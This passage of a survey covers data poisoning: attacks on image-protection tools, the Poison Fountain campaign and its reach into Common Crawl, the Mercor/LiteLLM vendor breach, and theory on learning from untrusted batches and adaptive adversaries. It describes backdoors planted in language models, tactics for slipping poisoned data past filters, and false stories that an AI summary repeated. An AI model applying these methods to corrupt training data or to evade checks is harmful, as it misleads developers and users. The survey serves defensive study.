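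Glaze's protection is weaker still. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, showed that ordinary techniques, such as enlarging an image with an upscaling program, greatly weaken such protections. Their study with human judges confirmed that copyists could get around every tool tested. They warn that these tools give artists a "false sense of security". *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports a similar result for general image-editing models. Its researchers expect the problem to get worse as those models improve, and they informed the makers of the tools they had defeated.

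The copyist also has more time. An artist has to choose a protection when posting the work and can't change copies that other people have already saved, so the copyist can wait for a better way to remove the protection.

Shan and colleagues wrote that even if developers learned to find every Nightshade image, the tool would still act as a "do-not-train" filter, because a developer who discards the image has done what the artist asked. This argument works against tools that only detect poisoned images, but not against LightShed, which also repairs them. It never applied to Glaze, because the copyist wants those particular pictures and has no reason to discard them. The cost of checking and repairing images might still persuade some companies to pay for a licence instead, but that incentive weakens as removal gets cheaper, and upscaling an image costs very little.

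### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, an anonymous group launched Poison Fountain, which asks website owners to add links that lead crawlers to corrupted material. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, summarises the first report, from the technology publication The Register. An unnamed source told The Register that the group's members work for major American AI companies, but no one has publicly confirmed this. The source described the material as code with logic errors and other bugs, and the group promises a "practically endless stream" of it on its website.

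The group's purpose goes beyond protecting anyone's work. It says on its website that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Many site owners who use similar tools have a more practical grievance. Alden (2026), in *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine*, explains that AI crawlers sometimes send a site so many requests that the effect resembles an attack meant to knock it offline. The program Iocaine tries to make this kind of scraping unprofitable by feeding nonsense to crawlers.

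Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence so far about what happens to poisoned material. They examined code from Poison Fountain by hand and found defects in 66.5 percent of the samples, including invented facts and misused commands. They then ran the samples through the published training-data filters for StarCoder2, a family of language models that write code. The filters kept 93.6 percent of the samples, compared with 95 percent of ordinary code from GitHub. They check whether a file is in a suitable format but don't test whether the program works.

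Some of this material has reached the web archives that developers use. The researchers looked up three addresses, disclosed on Reddit, that served output from Poison Fountain or from "tarpits", programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from these addresses. The researchers found only one page in FineWeb, a finished training dataset, and it came from a tarpit. Reaching an archive is only a first step toward affecting a model, and there is no public evidence that Poison Fountain has made any deployed model worse.

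Comparing the 564 documents with the 250 that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment is misleading, because those 250 all taught one response to a secret phrase. Poison Fountain's samples contain many kinds of error, and any correct program can counteract them. The group also wants models to get worse in general, so average error is the right measure of the harm here, though it is a poor one for backdoors. For that goal, the poisoned share of the training data matters. Even if one monthly crawl of 2 billion pages contained all 564 documents, they would make up 0.00003 percent of it. The main exception would be a rarely used programming library. If the fountain often misused the same one, a few hundred samples could outnumber the correct examples.

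Poison Fountain is another case of many people relying on one source. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for popular forum software, uses the group's material by default. So does Miasma, a separate program whose developers say they have no connection with the group. A thousand unconnected websites could therefore serve samples from the same generator. Model developers can request as many samples from it as they like and train a filter on them, as Foerster and colleagues did with Nightshade, and that filter would work on every site at once. A site owner who wrote faulty code by hand would be much harder to catch, but could hardly write enough of it to matter.

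### Self-defence and harm to others

The artists' main defense is that they own the pictures they alter. The pictures also still look right to human viewers, and nobody has to train on them. A site owner can have a stronger defense. By default, the forum add-on also marks the corrupted pages as off-limits to crawlers, so a developer whose crawlers follow that instruction collects none of them. Nightshade images carry no such warning unless the artist adds one.

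Some people in the movement go beyond these limits. Members of a Reddit forum called PoisonAI publish false stories for AI systems to pick up. According to Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026), the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated one of these stories as fact in June 2026, stating that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The summary relied on pages it had just retrieved, so the episode is not evidence about training data. The forum members' conduct still clearly differs from that of artists and site owners who poison their own work, because people can also read the false stories and the members were not protecting anything they had made.

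The main objection to poisoning is that it may harm the wrong people. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that large companies filter their data thoroughly, while the specialised systems that hospitals and banks use often depend on narrower datasets with fewer checks. It gives no example of this harm, but the concern fits the evidence on dataset size, since the same number of bad examples makes up a larger share of a small dataset. The developers of a small system may also never have ignored anyone's wishes, because they often train on archives that others have crawled, and those archives may not record which owners had asked AI companies to stay away.

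## Compromised data vendors and learning from untrusted batches

Large developers also train on data gathered by others, and they pay for much of it. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have paid Scale AI and similar companies billions of dollars to hire people who teach models to write code and prose. These vendors deliver whole datasets, so someone who breaks into one vendor's systems might be able to corrupt the work of thousands of honest contractors.

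### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. In March 2026, hackers got into Mercor's systems through LiteLLM, an open-source package that programmers use to connect their software to AI services.

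LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran on their own code. The hackers apparently stole a developer's credentials through Trivy and used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March. The versions stayed online for about 40 minutes. They searched each computer that installed them for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, and sent what they found to the hackers. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates the release to 27 March, but Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its contractors, says the intruder had access between 24 and 30 March, which fits the earlier date.

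Security firms link the malicious versions to a group called TeamPCP. A second group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have Mercor's data. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reported the claim as hundreds of gigabytes, and Nolan reported it as up to four terabytes. According to The Next Web, the hackers' claims and court filings describe 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Mercor has confirmed that the intruder downloaded data, including personal information, but has not said publicly how much.

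The stolen files may also have exposed the AI companies' secrets about how they select training data and what instructions they give labellers. Meta paused its work with Mercor, which a spokesperson confirmed to the Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026).

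In June, Mercor (2026) announced that it had completed its investigation. It said the impact on customer information was "very limited", because many customers have the contractors work on the customers' own platforms. It also said that all frontier labs had increased their work with it in recent months. But Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta has ended its work with Mercor. Both statements could be true if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. Investors don't seem to have lost confidence, since in November they valued the company at $20 billion, twice its valuation before the breach.

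### What the intruder could have changed

Every account so far describes theft, and nobody has publicly reported that the intruder altered any training data. The lack of such reports is fairly weak evidence that the data are intact, because companies seldom publish findings of altered data, and Mercor did not mention checking for it in its closing statement.

The same access might also have let an intruder tamper with the data. Cloud keys and database passwords often allow writing as well as reading, though it is not publicly known whether the ones stolen from Mercor did. An intruder with write access could have read all the training data stored there and replaced any part of it before customers received it. Within that vendor's data, this would be nasty noise. Data that contractors produced on a customer's own platform would have been safer, because the intruder would have needed access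 to that platform too.

Stealing data without altering it can also make a later attack more dangerous. A web publisher usually has to guess what a developer's data contain, but someone with a stolen copy can see which topics have few examples and how the developer checks the labels. The thief is no longer an oblivious adversary with respect to the stolen data, even if they never had write access.

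Developers can limit the damage by keeping a dated copy of every delivery. An intruder who arrives on 24 March can't change the copies that developers already hold. If the vendor later sends the same data again, developers can compare fingerprints, as with the image datasets. If the intruder altered the data before the first delivery, developers can only check it against other information, such as what other vendors have supplied.

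### Why it helps to know who supplied each example

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, studied how much a learner gains from knowing which examples came from the same source. Their main example is a company that wants to learn from people's phones which words tend to follow a given phrase. Each phone holds too little data, so the company has to combine data from many phones, and some users may be trying to embarrass the company. Qiao and Valiant compare such an attack to the "Google bombing" campaign that had made George W. Bush's biography the top search result for "miserable failure" by 2006.

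In their model, each source supplies a batch of n examples. A share ε of the sources is bad and can supply anything, even after seeing all the honest batches. Each honest source draws its examples independently from a distribution within a distance η of a common target. (In the earlier models, η was a noise rate.) The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same set of outcomes. If 30 percent of one vendor's comments and 40 percent of another's are abusive, and the comments don't otherwise differ, the distance is 0.1.

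If a learner pools all the examples to estimate the target distribution, its error can be about η + ε. Qiao and Valiant show that a learner that keeps the batches separate can reduce this to the order of η + ε/√n. Suppose 5 percent of the sources are bad, each source supplies 10,000 examples, and the honest sources all draw from the same distribution. The error is then about 0.0005 instead of 0.05, leaving aside constants and sampling error.

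To see where the improvement comes from, suppose the forum buys 10,000 labelled comments from each of 100 vendors and wants to estimate the share that is abusive. The true share is 30 percent, and five of the vendors are bad. If those five mark every comment as abusive, the share in the pooled data rises to 33.5 percent. If they instead gave every comment a label that honest vendors almost never use, that label's share would rise by nearly 5 percentage points.

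The forum can easily detect the trick by looking at each vendor separately. An honest vendor's batch contains about 3,000 abusive comments, typically give or take about 46 by chance, so nearly all honest vendors report between 29 and 31 percent. The median of all 100 reports is also in that range, because the five bad vendors are too few to move it far. A vendor that reports 100 percent can't have done so by chance, so the forum can discard its batch.

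To avoid notice, the bad vendors have to report a figure that an honest vendor could have reported, such as 31 percent. Each is then off by only one percentage point, and because they make up 5 percent of the vendors, they shift the average by 0.05 points, which is the 0.0005 in the formula. Honest vendors' reports vary less when batches are larger. With a million comments from each vendor, nearly all the honest reports would fall within a tenth of a point of the truth, and the bad vendors' influence would shrink by another factor of ten.

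The forum can't eliminate this influence by finding more vendors. Suppose it wants to know whether the true share is 30 percent or 30.05 percent. An honest vendor would find 3,000 abusive comments on average in the first case and 3,005 in the second. Chance moves the count by about 46, so the two patterns of honest reports differ by only about 4 percent. Bad vendors make up 5 percent of the total, so they can supply batches that fill in this difference and make the overall pattern the same in both cases. The forged jokes created the same kind of tie, but here the forgers have to imitate whole batches. Qiao and Valiant's general version of this argument implies that with 5 percent bad sources and 10,000 examples from each source, an error of about 0.0002 is unavoidable, even with infinitely many vendors.

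### Finding the bad batches

With more than two possible outcomes, a bad vendor's data may look normal on each outcome but not on some combination of them. Suppose the forum sorts comments into 20 categories. A vendor could report slightly too many comments in each of ten categories and slightly too few in the other ten. The forum would see this clearly only if it added up the counts for the right ten categories.

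Qiao and Valiant's main algorithm avoids this problem by checking every possible set of outcomes. There are about a million sets for 20 categories and about a trillion for 40, so the algorithm soon becomes too slow to run. Their guarantee also holds only if fewer than one source in 900 is bad.

Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, found a much faster algorithm, which works as long as fewer than half of the batches are bad. For a given set of outcomes, it does the following:

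1. It calculates each batch's share of examples in the set and takes the median of those shares.
2. It gives a score of zero to every batch close to the median. Any other batch gets a score equal to the square of its distance from the median.
3. If the scores add up to more than a fixed limit, it deletes batches at random, choosing those with high scores more often, until the total is below the limit.

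The algorithm looks for sets with high totals without checking every set. Each batch it deletes has at least a 95 percent probability of being bad, so it loses few honest ones. It then averages the remaining batches.

With the constants in the paper, the algorithm tolerates more than the idealised formula suggests. For the forum's 100 vendors, every batch within about 7 percentage points of the median gets a score of zero, and the limit on the total score is about 0.058. If five vendors mark everything abusive, each scores 0.7², or 0.49, and the algorithm deletes all five. If they all report 40 percent as abusive, each scores only 0.01, so their total of 0.05 is under the limit. They stay and shift the average by half a percentage point. This error of 0.005 is ten times what the formula gives without constants, but a tenth of the worst case for pooled data.

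The proven guarantee is weaker still. The bound in Jain and Orlitsky's theorem includes a constant factor of 100. When 5 percent of batches are bad and each batch has 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.04, which hardly improves on 0.05. Proofs of this kind often use constants larger than necessary, and the algorithm did much better in simulations. With up to 49 percent bad batches, it ran in a fraction of a second and was nearly as accurate as a method that knew which batches were bad. A cleverer adversary than the simulated ones might do more damage.

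A more serious limitation for buyers of training data is that the theorem requires many sources. Ignoring constants, it requires k/(ε² ln(1/ε)) batches, where k is the number of possible outcomes and ε is the fraction of sources that are bad. If 5 percent are bad, that is about 270 batches for a question with two answers and nearly 7 million for a distribution over 50,000 words, far more than any developer has vendors. With fewer batches, ordinary sampling error dominates. A hundred vendors with 10,000 examples each can't provide a good estimate of how often people use each of 50,000 words, even if all the vendors are honest. These methods therefore suit simple summaries, such as the share of medical answers that contain a warning, better than the full distribution that a language model learns.

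A developer could get more batches by treating each contractor as a separate source. Mercor alone has nearly five million experts. Separating contractors would help against dishonest ones, but an intruder in the vendor's systems might corrupt every contractor's batch at once, so the whole vendor counts as one source against that threat.

Some distributions can be learned from fewer batches because they have a regular shape, such as a single peak. Chen, Li and Moitra's *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) uses this, although for distributions in general their method needs far more batches and time than Jain and Orlitsky's. Their follow-up, *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020), gives a faster and simpler algorithm. This algorithm is relevant when the outcomes have a natural order, such as when vendors rate how abusive a comment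 is on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

### Honest vendors who disagree

The calculations so far assume that honest vendors all draw from the same distribution. Real vendors hire different people, write different instructions and may collect different comments. If an honest vendor's distribution can be as far as 0.1 from the target, almost all of the hundredfold improvement disappears, because the error is about 0.1 with separate batches and about 0.15 with pooled data.

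Most of the remaining error does not come from the bad vendors. The honest vendors might all share a bias, for instance because they all hire labellers who are quick to take offence. They would then agree on 40 percent when the true share is 30 percent, and comparing them could not reveal the error.

The forum might be content to learn the honest vendors' average, even if those vendors share a bias. Disagreement among them still lets bad vendors shift the average further. If honest reports range from 20 to 40 percent around an average of 30, five bad vendors in a hundred can all report 40 percent without standing out. This shifts the average by half a point, ten times as much as they could when the honest vendors agreed.

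Buyers can reduce these differences by collecting the comments themselves and giving each vendor a random selection and the same instructions. The remaining differences come mostly from the labellers. Random selection also limits what a bad vendor can do, as it does with colluding crowdworkers, but an intruder who controls the whole batch can still replace the comments before delivery.

### Three vendors, two or one

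A developer is more likely to have three vendors for a subject than a hundred. If one of the three is compromised, ε is 1/3, and pooled data can be wrong by as much as 0.33. Jain and Orlitsky's simple remedy is to average the two vendors' estimates that are closest to each other.

Suppose the true figure is 30 percent and the honest vendors report 29.8 and 30.3. If the bad vendor reports 45, the forum discards that report and gets 30.05. If the bad vendor reports 30.6, the closest pair is 30.3 and 30.6, and the forum gets 30.45. The bad vendor's report is included only if it is nearly as close to one honest report as the honest reports are to each other, so it can't do much harm.

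The forum can't tell which of two disagreeing vendors to believe, and with only one vendor it has nothing to compare. The table shows approximate errors, again without constants or sampling error.

| Vendors | Examples from each | Pooled | Kept separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 bad | 100 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 5 in 100 bad | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 5 in 100 bad, honest ones up to 0.1 from the target | 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
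| 1 in 3 bad | 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.003 |
| 1 in 2 bad | Any number | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The only vendor is bad | Any number | 1 | 1 |

The last row can apply even to a developer with many vendors. Suppose it has 20, each supplying data on a different field, and an intruder corrupts the one that covers tax law. Only 5 percent of the vendors are corrupted, but that one supplies all the tax law data. The other 19 can't help, because none of their data covers tax law.

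The developer can cross-check a field without buying more data by splitting an order for 30,000 examples among three vendors. Smaller batches loosen the check slightly, but the developer can now detect a large distortion by any one vendor. It may still prefer a single supplier if few companies can find enough tax lawyers, or if it doesn't want to reveal its methods to three companies.

### Vendors with a common weakness

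Splitting an order among vendors helps only if an intruder is unlikely to compromise most of them at once. The LiteLLM attack shows how this assumption can fail, since Mercor described itself as one of thousands of affected companies.

Suppose a developer has 20 vendors, and each has a 5 percent chance of a breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance that at least half of the vendors are breached is about one in 90 million. If breaches can come only through a software package that all 20 use, and that package has a 5 percent chance of being attacked, there is a 5 percent chance that all 20 are breached. The developer expects one breached vendor in both cases, but it is far more likely to lose its honest majority in the second. Developers would therefore need to know what software their vendors share, which customers rarely ask.

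One vendor can also affect many customers. Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the capabilities Mercor built for the frontier labs are spreading to developers of open models and Fortune 500 companies. He presents this as an advantage because the labs and the other businesses draw on the same network of experts. But if several models learned from the same corrupted data, someone comparing their answers might take agreement as a sign that the answers were right.

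### Learning a rule from several vendors

The untrusted-batches model concerns frequencies, but the forum needs a rule that labels new comments. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues studied this problem in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020). Kearns and Li had proved that when an adversary controls a fixed share of the examples, no amount of data can bring the error close to zero. Konstantinov and colleagues showed that if the adversary instead controls a fixed minority of the sources, the error can approach zero as the honest sources supply more data.

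The forged jokes from the first section show the difference. One comment in ten was a joke, and the adversary controlled one example in eleven. Suppose that eleven vendors supply 100 comments each, and the bad one sends 100 copies of the joke with the wrong label. The ten honest vendors supply 1,000 comments, including 100 jokes with the right label. The pooled data then has equal numbers of right and wrong labels for the joke, so the learner can only guess which is right.

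The learner can break the tie if it knows which vendor supplied each comment. Konstantinov and colleagues' method compares vendors by checking whether any rule in the class has very different error rates on their data. The true rule makes no errors on the ten honest batches but gets every example from the bad vendor wrong, so the learner discards that vendor because its data don't resemble most of the others'. The bad vendor could avoid this by sending an ordinary batch in which only the ten or so jokes have the wrong label, but then the honest vendors' correctly labeled jokes would outnumber its mislabeled ones by about 100 to 10.

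The protection is weaker for inputs that honest vendors rarely see. If the joke made up only one comment in 1,000, the ten honest batches would contain about one copy in total. A bad vendor could include two mislabeled copies without looking unusual, and would win the vote. Larger batches protect rarer inputs. With 10,000 comments from each vendor, the honest batches would contain about 100 copies in total, so the bad vendor would need over 100 to win. That would look unusual, because each honest vendor would have only about ten.

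They don't protect against a trigger that honest vendors never use. The forum's 100 vendors supply a million comments in total, so an error of 0.0005 still allows 500 planted ones. In the experiment on web publishers, 250 planted documents were enough to teach a language model a backdoor. The forum could search for patterns that occur in only one vendor's data, but honest batches also contain many of these, such as people's names and unusual phrases.

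### When most of the vendors are bad

As with crowdworkers, the data alone can't show which answer is right once half or more of the sources are bad. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant's *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) considers two weaker goals that are still achievable. In both cases, at least a share α of the data is assumed to be genuine, and the rest can be anything.

In list-decodable learning, the learner gives a short list of answers, at least one of which must be roughly right. Suppose the forum has ten vendors and at least three are honest. Three report about 15 percent, three report about 30, and four report about 45. The forum can use the same counting as with the blocs of crowdworkers to narrow the truth down to three candidates, but it can't tell which is right, and the largest group may well be wrong.

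Semi-verified learning adds a small number of examples that the learner knows to be genuine, like the client's own ratings in the same researchers' work on crowdworkers. If the forum carefully labels 400 random comments itself, its estimate of the share will typically be within about 2.3 points of the truth. The candidates are 15 points apart, so the forum will pick the right one about 99.9 percent of the time. It can then use the honest group's 30,000 comments, whose average is typically within 0.3 points of the truth.

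A smarter group of bad vendors would report 33 percent instead of 45. The forum often couldn't distinguish 33 from 30 using its 400 comments, so it might choose the wrong group and end up 3 points off. It would then do no better than if it had ignored the vendors and used only its own comments. For estimating a single number, semi-verified learning therefore offers little protection beyond what the verified examples alone provide.

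It helps more when there are many numbers to learn. Suppose the forum wants the averages of 10,000 features of its comments. Small errors in each average add up to a large overall error, so 400 verified examples are far too few to estimate them all accurately. Choosing among three complete lists of averages is much easier, and 400 examples may be enough. In general, the number of verified examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

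Later papers extend both ideas. *A Data Prism* (2017) covers crowds in which only a very small share of evaluators are reliable, but its method needs an enormous number of evaluators. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) allows most workers to be adversarial and the rest to make mistakes that follow the Massart model. The learner can occasionally consult someone who always labels correctly. It needs fewer labels if it can also ask workers to compare two items, which is often easier than judging one.

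The choice can only be as good as the best candidate on the list. In earlier methods, that candidate could be quite inaccurate, because bad data close to the genuine data pulled the estimate away from the truth. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) shows that a learner can get a better candidate by accepting a longer list, if the data follow a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions. The best candidate can be as close to the truth as desired, though the list grows very quickly as the required accuracy increases. Choosing from a longer list takes few extra verified examples, so the result also improves semi-verified learning. It doesn't directly apply to the data that vendors sell, which are much less regular than a bell curve.

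All the semi-verified methods depend on examples the intruder could not have changed. Foody writes that Mercor provides companies with both training data and evaluations of their models. A customer that uses one vendor's evaluations to check that vendor's training data may be relying on a test that the same intruder could have altered.

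## The cases compared, and when the difference between models matters

The table compares the attackers on the five questions from the first section. Its last column gives the milder assumption behind common methods or estimates, such as the assumption in Dawid and Skene's model that crowdworkers make errors independently.

| Who corrupts the data | What changes | Who picks the examples | What they see | How to count it | Harm | Mildest model that covers them | Milder assumption often made |
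|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who guess | Labels | Chance | Nothing relevant | Rate | Higher average error | Random classification noise | Correct labels |
| Crowdworkers who copy an AI | Labels | Chance | The item | Share of workers who copy | Errors wherever the AI errs | Massart noise if copiers are few, otherwise agnostic | Independent errors |
| Crowdworkers who collude | Labels | The group, unless tasks are random | Their own tasks, pooled | Corrupt workers | Errors on chosen items | Agnostic | Independent errors |
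| Annotators who sabotage a topic | Labels | The annotators, within their assignments | Their own pairs | Share of the topic's labels | Wrong answers on the topic | Agnostic | Random classification noise |
| Annotators who also write prompts | Prompt and label | Nobody; they supply their own | Their own conversations | Unclear; tests varied the share | Backdoor | Oblivious additive contamination | Agnostic (labels only) |
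| Web publishers | Additions | Nobody; clean pages stay | The public web | Number of documents | Backdoor | Oblivious additive contamination | The same, with a fixed rate |
| Buyers of lapsed domains | Images, not captions | The buyer, among lapsed domains | The public list of addresses | Number of images | Errors on chosen images | Nasty noise | Additive contamination |
| Propaganda networks | Additions | Nobody; clean pages stay | The public web | Share of the text on a topic | False answers on neglected topics | Oblivious additive contamination | The same, with one rate for the whole corpus |
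| Artists | Their own pictures | Nobody; each has only their own | Little | Share of a subject's images | One subject drawn wrongly | Oblivious additive contamination | Independent mistakes |
| Sites that serve Poison Fountain | Additions | Nobody; clean pages stay | Little | Rate | Higher average error | Oblivious additive contamination | Independent mistakes |
| Intruder at a data vendor | Whole examples | The intruder, within the vendor's data | Everything stored there | Corrupt vendors | Any | Nasty noise within the vendor's data | Independent mistakes by contractors |

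Four of these attackers can choose which existing examples to corrupt: colluding crowdworkers, annotators who sabotage a topic, buyers of lapsed domains, and an intruder at a vendor. The crowdworkers and annotators lose that choice if examples are assigned at random. Only the domain buyers and the intruder can also remove other people's clean examples. Attackers who work through their own web pages can only add examples, apart from replacing a few of their own pages or pictures.

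In several rows, many people make the same errors. Colluding crowdworkers do this deliberately, but more often the errors have a shared source, such as an AI that many workers paste from, a tool that many artists run, or a server that many websites link to. None of the formal models has a parameter for correlation between errors. The agnostic model and nasty noise cover correlated errors only because they don't restrict how errors relate to one another. A client who suspects only copying may therefore have to use a model that also allows for sabotage.

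A single corruption rate for the whole dataset works well in only two rows, those for crowdworkers who guess and for Poison Fountain. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) overgeneralizes when it says that the number of poisoned samples, not the rate, determines whether poisoning works. Its evidence is the 250-document experiment, which tested backdoors, whereas the number of Nightshade images needed grew with the number of honest ones. A rate is also the natural measure of general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments in which gibberish or text that switches to French made up a set share of all tokens in the training data of four sizes of language model, and it plots the effect on clean text.

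The errors in the last column include mistakes about independence, deletions and how to count, but none are about what the attacker sees. This is fortunate for developers, because an attacker's view of the data matters less than one might expect.

### Seeing the sample

An adaptive adversary chooses its corruptions after seeing the finished sample, while an oblivious one must choose beforehand. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, by Blanc, Lange, Malik and Tan, gives a toy algorithm for which this makes a large difference. Adapted to the forum, the algorithm counts the abusive comments and reports whether the count is a multiple of 100. Among 100,000 comments, the count will be about 30,000, typically give or take 145, so the answer is yes about 1 percent of the time. An oblivious adversary can raise or lower the expected count, but the probability stays near 1 percent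 because the actual count still varies by chance. An adaptive adversary can see the count and make the answer yes every time by changing at most 50 labels.

Few useful learners depend on anything so fragile. Many are statistical-query algorithms, which need only estimates of averages over the data, each accurate to within some tolerance τ. One such average is the share of comments that contain a certain word and are abusive.

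Suppose the forum wants to estimate what share of its comments is abusive, and an adversary can change 2 percent of the labels. An oblivious adversary can shift the expected share from 30 to 32 percent, so the share in the sample will be 32 percent, give or take about 0.15 percentage points. An adaptive adversary might see a share of 30.15 percent in the sample and raise it to 32.15 percent. Neither can get much past 32 percent, because the adaptive adversary learns only the chance fluctuation from the sample, and that fluctuation shrinks as the sample grows.

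A learner asks many such questions, and each can depend on the earlier answers. Blanc, Lange and their co-authors prove that, with high probability, some oblivious adversary could have produced the whole set of answers, to within τ. Otherwise, some weighted combination of the questions would have an average that no oblivious adversary could produce, and the argument for a single question rules this out. For k questions and a failure probability δ, the proof needs a sample on the order of

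(k log(1/τ) + log(1/δ))/τ².

If the adversary can delete a share η of the data, the sample has to be larger than in the standard bound without an adversary by a factor of 1/(1 − η)², which is only 1.23 when η is 10 percent.

A statistical-query algorithm that withstands an oblivious adversary therefore also withstands the corresponding adaptive one, unchanged. If the adversary can change only labels, the oblivious version is the agnostic model, and theorists call the adaptive version nasty classification noise. The two models are equivalent for these algorithms, which also justifies how many papers explain the agnostic model. They describe someone who edits the labels of a finished sample, like the forum's moderator with a grudge, although the formal definition fixes the corruption before the sample is drawn.

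In 2022, every algorithm that Blanc, Lange and their co-authors knew to have proven robustness to adversarial noise could be written in statistical-query form. They also mention a natural case where adaptivity does harm. A Lasso-based method for selecting relevant features withstands an oblivious adversary but often picks the wrong features when an adaptive one adds data. Their second theorem shows that when the adversary can only add data, any algorithm can be protected by collecting more data than it needs and using a random part of it.

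### The cost of covering every algorithm

*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, by Blanc and Valiant, extends this remedy to all the standard types of corruption. An algorithm that needs n examples collects a larger number m and uses only a random n of them. In the toy example, the forum could count the abusive comments in a random sample of 10,000 from its 100,000 comments. The adaptive adversary can still control the total number of abusive comments, but not how many fall into the sample, so the answer is again yes only about 1 percent of the time.

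Their proof requires m to be on the order of n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴, where ε is the largest acceptable difference between what the two adversaries can achieve, and d is the number of forms an example can take after corruption, including its original form. For an adversary who can only flip a label between two values, d is 2. If n is 1,000 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives about 5 quadrillion examples, ignoring constants. No one could collect that many, so the theorem is more useful for showing which models are equivalent in principle than for choosing a sample size.

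The bound may be far from the best possible, but some tasks do require many more examples. Blanc and Valiant prove this for estimating how many different items a source can produce. Suppose the forum wants to estimate its number of accounts from a random sample of comments, and all accounts are equally active. If there are a million accounts, 10,000 comments will include about 50 pairs from the same account, and the forum can estimate the number of accounts from the number of pairs. An oblivious adversary who removes 1 percent of the comments barely changes this estimate. An adaptive adversary who removes 1 percent, or 100 comments, can break up all the pairs, which makes the forum seem to have far more accounts than it does.

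The pairs would outnumber the deletions only if the forum had more than 20,000 comments. This threshold grows in proportion to the number of accounts, whereas the sample needed against an oblivious adversary grows only with the square root of that number.

If the adversary can turn an example into anything, d is the number of possible examples. For documents of 1,680 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, (ln d)² is about 330 million, and the required sample grows by a similar factor. Some dependence on the number of possible examples is unavoidable. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) construct a family of distributions over infinitely many possible examples. A learner can estimate these distributions when an oblivious adversary adds data, but not when an adaptive one does, however large the sample. They call their problem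 somewhat contrived, and computers store data in a finite number of bits, so this is mainly a limit on what theorists can prove.

Blanc and Valiant also conclude that keeping a dataset private gives little more protection than publishing it. Stealing the data from a vendor could still help a real attacker, though. Their oblivious adversary can already tailor its corruption to the distribution behind the data, but a real outsider might learn that distribution only from the stolen copy.

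### Choosing which examples to corrupt

In their 2025 paper on nasty noise, Blanc and colleagues divide the nasty adversary's advantage over the malicious one into two parts. The malicious adversary can corrupt only randomly selected examples, while the nasty adversary sees the whole sample and can choose which clean examples to remove. According to the results on adaptivity, the advantage of seeing the whole sample disappears with enough data, leaving only the advantage of choosing which examples to remove.

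How much the removals matter depends on whether the learner must work for every distribution of inputs or only for one. Suppose the adversary removes all 60 comments that contain a certain slur from the forum's 1,000. The remaining comments look like an honest sample from a forum where nobody uses the slur. A learner that works for every distribution also works for that forum. It may misclassify comments that contain the slur, but this adds at most 6 percentage points to its error on the real forum.

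Blanc and colleagues turn this argument into a general theorem. If an efficient learner reaches an error of ε on every distribution under malicious noise at rate η, then some efficient learner reaches an error only slightly above ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same rate. At 5 percent corruption, the limit for malicious noise is 5.3 percent, and putting that into the formula gives 10 percent, the known limit for nasty noise.

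A learner designed for a single distribution may depend on exactly the examples that the adversary removes. In this setting, the gap between the two kinds of noise can be arbitrarily large. For any ratio, say 1,000, Blanc and colleagues construct a class of rules that an efficient learner can learn accurately when malicious noise affects a share η of the data. No efficient learner can learn the same class to even 51 percent accuracy when nasty noise affects a share of only η/1,000.

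In the construction, some of the labels spell out a coded message that leads to a secret key, with each bit repeated across many inputs. The other labels look random to anyone without the key. Under malicious noise, the adversary can insert false copies of a bit but can't choose to remove the true ones, so the learner ignores any bit whose labels contradict each other. It uses the remaining bits to produce a short list of possible messages, then tests the resulting keys on the random-looking labels.

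Under nasty noise, the adversary can overwrite the true copies, so the learner sees no contradiction that would reveal the corruption. The coded messages contain very few 1s, so the adversary can change every 1 to a 0 with few corruptions, and the learner then sees only 0s whatever the message was.

The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. No one has proved this, but cryptographers routinely assume it. The separation also applies only to learners that finish in a reasonable time, not to an exhaustive search.

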